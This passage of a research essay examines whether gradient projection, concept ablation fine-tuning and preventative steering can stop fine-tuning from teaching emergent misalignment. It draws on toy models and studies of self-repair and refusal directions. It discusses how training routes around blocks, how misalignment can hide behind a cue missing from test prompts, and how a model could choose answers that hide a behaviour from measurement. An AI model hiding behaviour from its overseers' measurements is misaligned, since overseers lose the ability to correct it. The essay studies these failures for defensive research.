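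McGrath's pirate example supports the claim much better. Every training answer is in pirate speech, so predicting it lowers the loss. But the pressure to learn the style may be weaker than this suggests, because once an answer has begun in pirate speech, a pretrained model can usually tell from the earlier words how it will continue. Learning the style probably lowers the loss most on the opening words, where the model has no such cue, so a developer who removed the style from those words might remove much of the pressure.

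That would change the training data rather than the gradient, and Goodfire's own proposals are closer to this. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) proposes changing the training signal so that the best solution no longer requires the unwanted concept.

### Whether other parameters can take over

A block can cover far more than the single weight in the toy model. A developer can remove a direction at every layer, or many directions at once, and the remaining parameters may be unable to produce the behaviour. Blocking a behaviour this completely is possible in principle, but difficult because trained networks tend to have spare components.

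*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed mathematical account of how a network recovers. The paper is from Goodfire, with McGrath as one of its two senior authors. It analyses activation ablation, which removes both the activation and the gradient along a direction, so it includes a form of gradient projection but blocks more.

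Their simplest network has two layers. The first, an encoder, multiplies the inputs by a matrix W. The second, called the head, turns the result into a prediction by taking its dot product with a vector w. The inputs are several useful features and one unwanted feature, x. The network trains until it uses all of them, and then the researchers project out the direction that encodes x and continue training. From that point, the column of W that carries x changes at the rate

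−(Pw) × E(δx)

Here Pw is the part of w that remains after the projection, δ is the prediction minus the correct answer, and E is the average over the data. Both factors are large from the start. Pw is large because the head still has to read the useful features. E(δx) is large because the predictions have just lost the contribution of x, so the errors now correlate with x. Neither factor depends on how completely the projection removed the old encoding, so even a perfect removal doesn't prevent a new encoding from starting to grow at the next step.

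The new encoding grows along Pw, a direction the head already uses for the useful features. This makes the behaviour harder to remove a second time, because a developer who finds the new direction and projects it out also removes some of the useful information.

The result also holds in networks with a residual stream. Training pushes every layer below the projection to write x back in along directions that later layers read. Layers above the projection can also write the removed direction back into the stream. McGrath's interview remark about later components is consistent with this, and Fel and colleagues note that lasting removal would require a projection at every later layer.

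They then trained a small residual network five times, with six useful features and one unwanted one. The best possible accuracy was 79.2% with the unwanted feature and 60.8% without it. After a projection along one fixed direction, the network returned to its best accuracy, and within 100 steps a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations, fitted to detect a feature) could again detect the unwanted feature perfectly.

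Updating the projection every 20 steps worked for longer, but not permanently. For a few hundred steps, the network rebuilt the feature between updates and lost it at each one. Then it began to encode the feature in a form that a linear projection doesn't remove. In all five runs, its accuracy immediately after a fresh projection was within one percentage point of the best possible by step 600 to 800.

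The new code was roughly a product of the unwanted feature and a useful one. Suppose a layer stores the product of an unwanted feature x and a useful feature c, each of which is equally often +1 and −1. Whether x is +1 or −1, the product is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so on its own it reveals nothing about x. A linear probe therefore can't detect x, and the projection has no direction to remove. But a later layer that also receives c can recover x exactly by flipping the product's sign whenever c is −1.

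This decoding needs a nonlinear layer above the projection. When Fel and colleagues removed that layer, leaving only a linear head, the network could not use the code and the behaviour stayed blocked. This was of little practical use because accuracy fell to chance, about 50%, compared with the 60.8% available from the useful features alone. Each update of the projection had also removed some of the useful information.

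These results don't transfer directly to a projection that edits only the gradient. Activation ablation removes a feature that the network already depends on, and the sudden loss of accuracy creates pressure to rebuild it. Gradient projection removes nothing, so it creates no such pressure, but if the network has not yet learned a behaviour that the loss rewards, the same kind of error exists from the start. Gradient projection also lets later layers read more strongly whatever the network already writes along the direction, as c did in the toy model, while activation ablation prevents this. Gradient projection should therefore be easier to get around when the loss rewards the behaviour.

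The gradient component along a single direction still affects what a model learns, though other parts of the training signal affect it too. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers and forced the gradient along its "evil" direction to point one way or the other. This raised or lowered how much of the trait the model learned, as they predicted. They also tested two known defences that shift this component, and found that removing the component altogether weakened one defence but not the other.

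### Whether the gradient reaches them

A network can contain parameters that could produce the behaviour but never receive a gradient to do so. In the toy model, suppose a starts at 0 instead of 0.1 and k is 0. If a is frozen at 0, the later layer receives no signal, so changing c has no effect on s. Changing b has no effect either. The gradients for b and c are therefore zero, and s stays at 0 however long training lasts, even though large values of a and c would produce the behaviour.

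Exact zeros like this are unusual in a trained network. More often the gradient is very small at first and then grows. For example, we can return to the original starting values and add a fourth route, pq, in which p writes a new direction and q reads it, both starting at 0.01. At first this route adds only 0.0002e to the growth rate of s, compared with 0.05e from c and b. But each weight speeds up the other's growth, so they grow exponentially. When a is frozen, the network now halves its initial error in roughly 55 steps instead of 139. Measuring the gradient at the start of training would have given almost no sign of this speedup.

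Fel and colleagues' small network showed a similar difference in timing between its two kinds of encoding. The ordinary linear encoding came back quickly because the head could already read it. The product code took hundreds of steps because the network had to learn both to write it and to read it, and neither is useful without the other. A blocked behaviour is therefore likely to return fastest where a later component already reads a suitable direction.

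### Whether training lasts long enough

Fine-tuning runs are often short, and developers usually shrink the step size toward zero as the run ends, so a projection that only delays a behaviour can be good enough. If training in the original toy model stops after 20 steps, *s* is about 0.98 without the block and 0.19 when *a* is frozen. After 1,000 steps, *s* is 0.99 even when *a* is frozen, and the same projection would appear to have failed.

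The faster a network can rebuild the behaviour, the less time the developer has before it returns. The small network that recovered within 100 steps had trained for 10,000 steps before the projection, so recovery took at most 1% as long as the original training. Fel and colleagues conclude that such interventions suit fine-tuning better than pretraining, where the network has far more time to recover. A developer can check for a delayed return by continuing a test run well beyond the planned length and measuring the behaviour throughout.

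### Whether something cheaper satisfies the loss first

So far, the toy model could lower the loss only by showing more of the behaviour. Real tasks usually have legitimate solutions too, so we add a legitimate skill t, which starts at 0, and change the loss to ½(1 − s − t)². The network can now bring the loss to zero with the behaviour, the skill or any mixture of the two. The skill grows at a rate equal to the error.

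Without a block, s and t grow at similar speeds, and by the time the loss reaches zero, s has gained about 0.5 and t about 0.4. When a is frozen, s grows at only 0.05 times the error, while t still grows at the full rate. Growth in t therefore removes nearly all the error, and s gains only about 0.04. Training for longer would not increase s further, because no error remains.

Freezing a was the same block as before, and it again cut the initial growth rate of s by 95%. The block failed completely when the behaviour was the only solution but worked well when the network had another one. Projection can be useful even if it leaves every alternative route to the behaviour open, provided that it makes those routes slower to learn than the legitimate solution.

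A legitimate solution gives weaker protection when it is only partly adequate. Fel and colleagues worked out a case in which a useful feature has a correlation of 0.95 with the unwanted one. After the projection, the network quickly starts to rely more on the useful feature while also rebuilding the unwanted one. If the developer stops training at the best moment, only 2.1% of the added loss remains, and the network has regained 53% of its original reliance on the unwanted feature. Without the useful feature, the network would have to regain about 86% to reach the same loss.

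If training continues, however, the network slowly returns to relying on the unwanted feature as much as it originally did. The useful feature can't account for the cases where the two features differ, so those cases keep producing errors that only the unwanted feature can correct. In the toy model, the protection was permanent because the skill t could completely replace the behaviour.

### Projecting against the behaviour itself

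The footnote is about predetermined directions. A developer can instead recompute the direction during training, as Sun and colleagues do, and remove from each update its component along the behaviour's current gradient over all the parameters.

In the toy model, the gradient of s with respect to (a, c, b, t) is (c, a, k, 0). The direction that lowers the loss is e times (c, a, k, 1). Removing its component along the gradient of s leaves (0, 0, 0, e), so only t changes. The skill grows to 0.9, the loss reaches zero, and s stays at 0.1.

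| Toy model | Initial growth rate of s | Final s | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 1.05e | 1.00 | 0 |
| a frozen | 0.05e | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gradient of s removed | 0 | 0.10 | 0.405 |
| No block, with a legitimate skill | 1.05e | 0.60 | 0 |
| a frozen, with a legitimate skill | 0.05e | 0.14 | 0 |
| Gradient of s removed, with a legitimate skill | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

Without the legitimate skill, the whole gradient lies along the gradient of s, so the projection removes all of it and the network learns nothing. When reducing the loss requires the behaviour, a complete block prevents the network from learning both the task and another way to produce the behaviour.

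In this example s stays exactly constant because the skill has a weight of its own. If the task also uses a or c, s stays constant only to first order. Suppose another part of the task requires raising c by 0.1 at the start, which alone would raise s by 0.01. The projection turns this into a step of about −0.0095 in a, 0.0990 in c and −0.0019 in b. The first-order effects on s cancel, but s still falls by about 0.0009 because the changes in a and c multiply. Errors of this size can add up over many steps, so the developer has to keep measuring s.

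The method also depends on an accurate estimate of the gradient of s. If the estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true gradient, the projection leaves about 10% (1 − 0.95²) of the original growth rate, about twice what freezing a left. When the loss strongly rewards the behaviour, even a fairly good estimate may therefore only slow the behaviour's growth.

When the unwanted behaviour is incidental to the task, the method should interfere very little with learning the task. The first training step on insecure code had a cosine similarity of 0.019 with the gradient of the preference for misaligned answers. Removing the step's component along that gradient would reduce its squared length by about 0.04%, so the network would still learn nearly everything about code that it would have learned from the full step.

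Gilligan-Lee and colleagues block one pair of input and output directions in each weight matrix. This covers many more places in the network than freezing a single weight, but it holds fixed only the links they chose in advance, not the behaviour itself. The network could therefore still learn the behaviour through another link.

### Four routes around a block

Later layers can learn to respond more strongly to a blocked direction. In the toy model, c rose from 1 to 2.8 while a stayed at 0.1. This can happen only if the network already writes something along the direction, which is likely for a trait such as malice that a model represents before any fine-tuning. To prevent it, the developer also has to stop later layers from changing how they respond to the direction.

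The network can also write the behaviour along a different direction. Suppose a later layer reads a two-number activation with the weights (0.8, 0.6), and the developer removes the direction (1, 0) from the gradient of the layer that writes the activation. The writing layer can still learn to write along (0, 1), which the later layer reads with a weight of 0.6. The behaviour then grows at 0.6² = 0.36 times its original rate, even if the later layer does not change how it reads. Researchers usually estimate the direction to remove from what the network writes, and this can differ from the direction that later layers read.

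A separate circuit can produce the behaviour without using the blocked layer, as b did. In a transformer, this circuit may be in another layer. Fel and colleagues point out that attention can also bring in the removed feature from a different token position. Projecting against the gradient of the measured behaviour covers such circuits without the developer having to find them, because any weight that affects the measurement appears in the measurement's gradient.

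That method does not cover inputs on which nobody measured the behaviour. In the toy model, suppose t now stands for the same unwanted behaviour, but appearing only when the prompt contains a certain cue. Suppose also that the training examples contain the cue and the developer's test prompts do not. The equations do not change, so the projection still holds the measured score at 0.1 while t grows to 0.9 and the loss falls to zero. The developer sees a low score and a finished task, but the model misbehaves whenever the cue appears. The developer cannot tell from these numbers alone whether t is a legitimate skill or a hidden version of the behaviour.

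There is some evidence of this in language models, such as the GPT-4.1 models whose misalignment appeared mainly when the prompt mentioned class materials. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a related result after an edit to a trained model's weights. A prompt that invited the unwanted behaviour moved the edited model's preferences back toward misaligned answers, past the study's threshold for counting the behaviour as having returned. That test used a single setting and an edit made after training, so it does not show how often gradient projection would fail in the same way. A developer can check for this failure by testing the model on prompts that resemble the training data as well as on neutral ones.

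### Rerouting does not require intention

In the interview, McGrath said that "the network wants to learn to be a pirate", which is shorthand for the effect of the loss on the weights. The toy model has three adjustable numbers, no goals and no information about being in training, and it still reroutes. Fel and colleagues call the process circumvention, and explain in a footnote that they "would rather not lend intentions to backpropagation". The gradient changes any weights that can still be adjusted to lower the loss, including those that a block doesn't cover.

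To deliberately influence its own training, a model would have to represent the fact that it was in training, predict how its answers would change it, and choose its answers accordingly. Fel and colleagues mention earlier researchers' suggestion that a model might deliberately delete a representation and relearn it later. None of the five premises depends on such an ability, so a failed projection is not evidence that a model has it.

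In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the answers, so the model can't affect the gradient by choosing what to write. Rerouting can still happen, because it needs only the loss and some unblocked weights. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so it could deliberately influence the update by choosing what to write. Projecting against a better estimate of the behaviour's gradient could reduce rerouting in either setting. It would not stop a model from choosing answers that hide the behaviour from the measurement, because the developer would then compute the gradient from misleading examples.

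## Spare components and duplicate directions

The argument against gradient projection holds only if parts of the network outside the block can also produce the behaviour. Two kinds of experiment support this. In one, researchers disable a component of a trained network and later components partly compensate, although no weights change. In the other, they find several directions that encode the same concept. Neither result shows rerouting, which happens only during training.

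### Later layers make up for a missing one

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of compensation in *The Hydra Effect*. They disabled one layer at a time in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. To disable a layer, they replaced its output with the output it gave on a different prompt.

They compared a layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the score of the model's top answer, with its total effect, which is how far that score falls when the layer is disabled. The two would be equal if no later layer reacted. For layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score, so disabling a layer that directly added 1 to the score lowered it by only about 0.3.

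Part of this recovery came from other attention layers. For example, when the researchers disabled attention in layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed more to the right answer. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score and now lowered it less. When the researchers disabled attention in layer 23, almost all the recovery came from feed-forward layers.

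An earlier study suggested that networks learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may occasionally break components during training, which would favour networks that can cope with the damage, but they call this conjecture.

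In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, while models processed ordinary text. In several model families, later components compensated for the missing head, but only partly and very unevenly. For the same head, the compensation could range from almost nothing on one token to more than the head's whole contribution on another.

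Some of the compensation came from normalization. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. This amplification made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide.

They traced another part to a few neurons that normally subtract some of what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 3 to an answer's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 1, for a total of 2. If a researcher disables the head, the neuron has nothing to respond to and stops subtracting. The score falls by 2 instead of 3, so the network seems to have repaired a third of the damage, even though no spare component has replaced the head.

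### Backups and counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this kind of release explains self-repair in general. They studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The team weakened and then reversed these neurons' signal in steps, and measured how much later components in the network contributed at each step.

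Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of later directions changed steadily with the strength of the main signal. A backup that switched on only when the signal was lost would have contributed the same amount until some threshold and then jumped. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, and straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others fairly well. Most of the 68 were counterweights, which already opposed the main neurons in the undisturbed model and opposed them less as the signal weakened.

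Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found similar opposition without disabling anything. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between their contributions. The pattern was absent early in pretraining and grew stronger as pretraining continued. Counterweights therefore seem to be normal in many models.

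They probably don't explain everything. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* mainly covers one task, and other experiments have found components that behave more like backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Three of these heads are mainly responsible for copying the right name into a sentence, and earlier research had identified eight backups. The backups look unimportant when researchers disable heads one at a time. If heads are ranked by the effect of disabling each one alone, a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time. If they are ranked by how much their importance grows once the three main heads are disabled, the figure is 94%.

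*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed ten of a model's heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one after another. As they did, the backup heads contributed more. Heads that normally suppress copied words did so less and less, and had almost stopped by the tenth removal.

Neither effect occurs when a developer projects the gradient, because no component has stopped working. Self-repair shows that trained networks often have spare capacity, but training may not use that capacity.

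The experiments suggest where a blocked behaviour could develop. A backup head already has most of the weights it needs, so training might have to change it only a little. Training could also get around a block by weakening a counterweight. In the example with scores of 3 and −1, weakening the neuron that subtracts could raise the total from 2 to 3 without changing the blocked head. A developer who tested components one at a time to decide what to block would probably miss the backups.

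The amount of spare capacity also seems to depend on the task. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that each layer corrects errors remaining in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. If so, several layers may be able to make the same correction, and a later one makes it when an earlier one has not. But they noticed that some basic heads, such as those that look up the previous token, did not seem to have replacements. The experiments here mostly test factual recall, ordinary text prediction and name copying, so they are weak evidence about how many components could produce a trait such as malice.

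### Counting the directions for one concept

A network might also store a concept along several directions, so that removing one leaves the others. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method that seems to count them. The method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, removes the direction the classifier uses, and trains another classifier on what is left, repeating until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

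They applied the method to gender in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. At first, a linear classifier could separate male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, about the same as guessing. For biographies encoded by the language model BERT, they used 300 rounds. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender.

Choosing the directions by hand worked much less well. After the researchers removed ten directions based on word pairs such as "woman" and "man", a classifier still reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of the iterative method.

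Far fewer directions have to be removed than the number of rounds suggests, though. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removes only the difference between the two groups' average vectors, and hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a concept is hidden from every linear classifier exactly when the groups have the same average vector. The averages of two groups differ along only one direction, so a single projection is enough.

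The iterative method takes longer because each classifier may use only part of the difference between two groups. Suppose the groups' averages differ by (2, 1), but the second coordinate is so noisy that the classifier relies entirely on the first. The method removes the direction (1, 0), which leaves a difference of (0, 1) for the next classifier to find. Removing the direction (2, 1) instead would have made the averages equal in one step.

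Making the averages equal doesn't remove every trace of a concept. After the 35 rounds, a small nonlinear network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy. He, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that even linear traces can survive within subgroups. They used *LEACE* to erase information about whether patients had a chest tube from the vectors that image models computed for chest X-rays. Tubes were strongly associated with one diagnosis. A classifier could still detect the tube afterward among patients who shared a diagnosis, because LEACE had made the averages equal across all patients but not within each diagnosis. Removing a misalignment direction averaged over many kinds of prompt could have the same weakness.

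Erasing a concept from existing activations is also easier than preventing a network from learning it. Suppose a network stores a concept equally in two numbers, so the averages for examples with and without the concept differ by (1, 1), and a later layer reads only the first number. Removing the (1, 1) direction from the activations makes the averages equal, which erases both copies. But removing the same direction from the gradient still lets training change the activations along (1, −1). This changes the first number, so the behaviour can still grow at half its original speed. A proof that removing one direction hides a concept therefore doesn't show that blocking one direction stops training from adding it.

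### Several directions for refusal

Earlier research suggested that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for others in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They counted a direction if adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them, with little effect on ordinary answers.

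They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions with no negative weights, so a cone built on (1, 0) and (0, 1) includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). All the models had refusal cones with up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as dimensions were added. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported larger cones.

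Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one refusal direction also weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, because the layers in between computed part of the second from the first. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that stayed at the same strength when they removed the others, and found several. Removing more of these together had a larger effect on refusal, though each additional direction added less. Removing several directions calculated from average activations at different layers did not increase the effect, which suggests that they were versions of the same direction.

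This is good evidence that one behaviour can have several partly separate mechanisms in the same model. If a developer removed only the best-known refusal direction from the gradient, training could still change the others. But the researchers searched for directions that could control refusal in finished models, and did not test whether training would strengthen one direction if another were blocked.

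### Whether misaligned models share a direction

For emergent misalignment, the evidence conflicts. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets have very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes that result and repeats the comparison with a wider range of data. The researchers fine-tuned two open models with 32 billion parameters, Olmo-3.1 and Qwen2.5, and calculated each direction from the model's average activations. The table gives the average similarity across layers.

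| Base model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
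| Qwen | Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

The directions agreed when both datasets contained advice or ordinary conversation, and agreed much less when one contained code. Rewriting medical advice as code changed the direction substantially. The earlier agreement may therefore have depended on the datasets' shared format.

Removing a misalignment direction taken from a different model made one model more misaligned. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. When Li and colleagues removed that model's own misalignment direction from its activations, the rate fell to 1.30%. When they instead removed the direction from the insecure-code model, it rose to 15.28%. They report this test for only one model, but it is a reason not to reuse a direction from another dataset. In gradient projection, such a direction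 could remove part of the update that was making the model less misaligned.

Models with different directions could still share some components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) finds three attention heads that matter in several misaligned models. Activations from these heads in one model could partly replace those in another.

The models' behaviour also differs. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. A single direction could produce these differences if it had different effects on different questions.

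Li and colleagues' comparison is the most relevant to rerouting. All their Olmo models started from the same weights, yet they became misaligned along directions that were sometimes almost perpendicular, so the original model had more than one way to become misaligned. But the researchers got the second direction by changing the training data, not by blocking the first and continuing with the same data. We therefore can't infer from the comparison whether a projection would push training from one direction to the other.

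### Which circuits fine-tuning uses

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, examined where in a network training puts a new behaviour. They trained small two-layer transformers on two tasks, copying either the first or the last token of a short string. The model had to infer the task from four examples in the prompt.

Some models were trained on an equal mix of two tasks, copying the first token and copying the last token. Others started with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an equal mix. The training mix changed how the models did the tasks. In the models trained on an equal mix throughout, both tasks depended on the second layer's attention, and disabling it reduced accuracy to 51.9% on one task and 42.9% on the other. In the models trained on the gradual mix, disabling it reduced accuracy to 2.06% on copying the first token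 but left it at 99.1% on copying the last token, which those models did mainly with the second layer's feed-forward part.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task and keep doing the other. To find out which components produced the refusals, they took activations from a prompt that the model refused, inserted them into a matched prompt for the other task one component at a time, and checked whether the model now refused it. In the models with the equal mix, only the attention in the second layer had this effect. In the others, both the attention and the feed-forward part did. In each case, fine-tuning had built refusal from the components that already did most of the copying. Where the two tasks shared a circuit, the models also began refusing the task they were supposed to keep.

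This resembles the toy model, where nearly all the early growth came from the weight that already had the strongest effect. If large models behave the same way, a developer can often predict where fine-tuning will first put a behaviour and block it there. The block will harm the wanted task more when that task depends on the same circuit. However, Bruijns and colleagues did not block the circuits that fine-tuning used, so their experiment shows which circuits fine-tuning uses first, but not which it would use if those were blocked.

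Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that freezing the parameters most critical to a model's safe behaviour did not stop fine-tuning from eroding it. This supports the idea that changes elsewhere in a network can get around a block, though in a case where doing so is easier. Fine-tuning can spoil an existing behaviour by changing the inputs the frozen parameters receive from earlier layers, or how later layers use their output. Learning a blocked behaviour may take much more training, because the remaining parameters have to produce it themselves.

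## Blocking the gradient compared with blocking the activation

Gradient projection changes only the weight updates. A developer can instead subtract the unwanted direction from the activations during training, so that later layers never receive it. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) proposed this method, CAFT, in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* and tested it on emergent misalignment. The subtraction also changes the gradient. In follow-up experiments on two models, the changed gradient mattered more in one and the changed activations mattered more in the other.

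### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

CAFT starts by finding the directions that fine-tuning leads a model to use. Casademunt and colleagues did this in two ways. One was to compare the activations of the original model with those of a model already fine-tuned on insecure code, then use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the perpendicular directions along which the differences varied most. The other was to take directions from a sparse autoencoder and rank them by several measures.

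The researchers then read the text that produced the most extreme values along each direction and selected the directions that seemed to represent something misaligned. Some of these were active on text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. This step used only the training data and the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts, so a developer would not need to know which questions bring out the misalignment.

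Finally, they repeated the fine-tuning on the same insecure code while subtracting the selected directions from the activations at chosen layers. The finished model runs without the subtraction.

With PCA directions, CAFT reduced misalignment 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Directions from the sparse autoencoder worked less well in both models. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list CAFT's scores beside those of their own 32-billion-parameter coding model. Without protection, 4.0% of that model's answers were misaligned, and 93.9% of its code completions were vulnerable, which is the behaviour the training data teach. CAFT's scores were 0.5% and 84.8% with PCA, and 2.4% and 87.3% with the sparse autoencoder. The original model already wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time, so the PCA version kept about 83% of the increase from unprotected fine-tuning. The misalignment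 scores imply an eightfold reduction with PCA rather than an 18-fold one, probably because the unprotected models in the two studies differed.

CAFT could have reduced misalignment by making the model learn less. To check, Casademunt and colleagues trained other models on fewer examples of insecure code. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than these models when both wrote vulnerable code at the same rate. Ablating random directions, or the top-ranked ones without inspecting them, reduced misalignment less. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early instead. They acknowledge that CAFT gives a better trade-off but point out that it needs interpretability work for every new model.

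The researchers also tried CAFT on multiple-choice tasks with a misleading cue. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but in every training example the correct pronoun also matched the gender usually associated with a profession. In the test examples, following the cue gave the wrong answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, test accuracy was often near zero, and CAFT raised it to nearly 100% in some cases. CAFT failed on a task that mixed pronoun questions with subject–verb agreement questions, because the researchers could not find separate directions for two such similar concepts.

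### Why ablating an activation also blocks the gradient

Let h be the activation vector at one layer, with the unwanted directions in the columns of U as before. CAFT replaces h with

h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h

and passes h′ to the later layers. The chain rule gives the gradient for h as the gradient for h′ multiplied by the rate at which h′ changes with h. That rate is the same matrix, so

gradient for h = (I − UUᵀ) × gradient for h′

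This is the projection formula again. Every layer before the subtraction receives a gradient with no component along the unwanted directions at that point.

For example, suppose h is (3, 4), the unwanted direction is (1, 0), and a later neuron has weights (2, 1). The neuron normally outputs 10. Under CAFT, it receives h′ = (0, 4) and outputs 4. If the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output, the gradient with respect to h′ is (2, 1), and the projection turns it into (0, 1) before it reaches the earlier layers.

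Ablation also affects the neuron's own weights. Their gradient equals the neuron's input, which is now (0, 4) instead of (3, 4), so training cannot make the neuron respond more strongly to the unwanted direction. Gradient projection does not prevent this, because the neuron still receives the 3. Fel and colleagues prove the same for their two-layer network, where ablation freezes both how the first layer writes the direction and how the second layer reads it. With LoRA, a layer can still read the direction through A's random starting values.

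When the developer stops subtracting, the neuron receives (3, 4) again. Its weight on the unwanted direction is still 2, so it uses the direction as the original model did. This adds 6 to its output, but the other weights adapted to the absence of that 6 during fine-tuning. This mismatch could explain some of the drop in task performance under CAFT.

### Separating the two effects

In a comment below the CAFT post, Casademunt described an experiment that applied each effect alone. One variant, "detached projection", subtracts the direction from the activations but treats the subtracted part as a constant when computing the gradient, so the full gradient passes through. The other, "gradient projection", leaves the activations unchanged and removes the direction only from the gradient passing through that layer. The numbers below continue the example, with the loss still rising by 1 per unit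 of output.

| Method | Neuron's output | Gradient for earlier layers | Gradient for the neuron's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10 | (2, 1) | (3, 4) |
| CAFT | 4 | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Detached projection | 4 | (2, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Gradient projection | 10 | (0, 1) | (3, 4) |

Casademunt ran the variants on Qwen and Mistral with the PCA directions. The text of the comment does not specify which result belongs to which model, so we call them A and B. In model A, detached projection worked nearly as well as CAFT, and gradient projection did not work. In model B, detached projection left the model about as misaligned as ordinary fine-tuning did, while gradient projection recovered most of CAFT's effect.

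The toy model from earlier suggests how detached projection can fail. Hiding a direction from later layers need not stop earlier layers from learning to write it. In the toy model, the early layer writes the behaviour's direction with strength a, but the later layer always receives 0 because of the subtraction. Raising a therefore doesn't lower the loss, and the gradient keeps pushing a up until something else removes the error. If the network can also learn a legitimate skill, a grows from 0.1 to about 1.06 before the skill removes the error. Once the developer stops subtracting, the behaviour's strength s is 1.10, compared with 0.60 if the developer had blocked nothing. Model B did better than this, as its misalignment was no worse than after ordinary fine-tuning.

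That leaves model A, where detached projection worked. A likely explanation comes from a method that does nearly the opposite of CAFT.

### Preventative steering

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in their 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*. The developer adds the unwanted direction to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterward. If the training data exhibit the trait, the added vector already produces it, so there is less pressure to change the weights to produce it.

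In the toy model without the legitimate skill, the early layer writes 0.1 and the loss is zero when s is 1. Adding 0.9 to what the early layer writes brings s to 1. The error is then zero, so no weight changes, and s returns to 0.1 when the developer removes the added vector. Adding only 0.5 leaves an error for training to correct, and s is about 0.42 after removal. Adding 1.5 overshoots, so the network learns to counteract the vector, and s is about −0.05 after removal.

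Steering can also interfere with learning the task. If the legitimate skill is available and the developer adds 0.9, the error is again zero from the start, so the network never learns the skill. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that preventative steering reduces a model's ability to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data.

Runjin Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. They expected that training a model to state things it did not know would also make it more likely to invent things. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but hallucination rose too. Adding the hallucination vector during training kept hallucination at its original level and did not lower the score on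 the MMLU knowledge test, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 79%.

They also steered the model while training it on correct medical answers, which do not encourage bad traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, and MMLU accuracy barely changed. This resembles the overshoot in the toy model, where the network learns to cancel a vector that does not help it fit the data.

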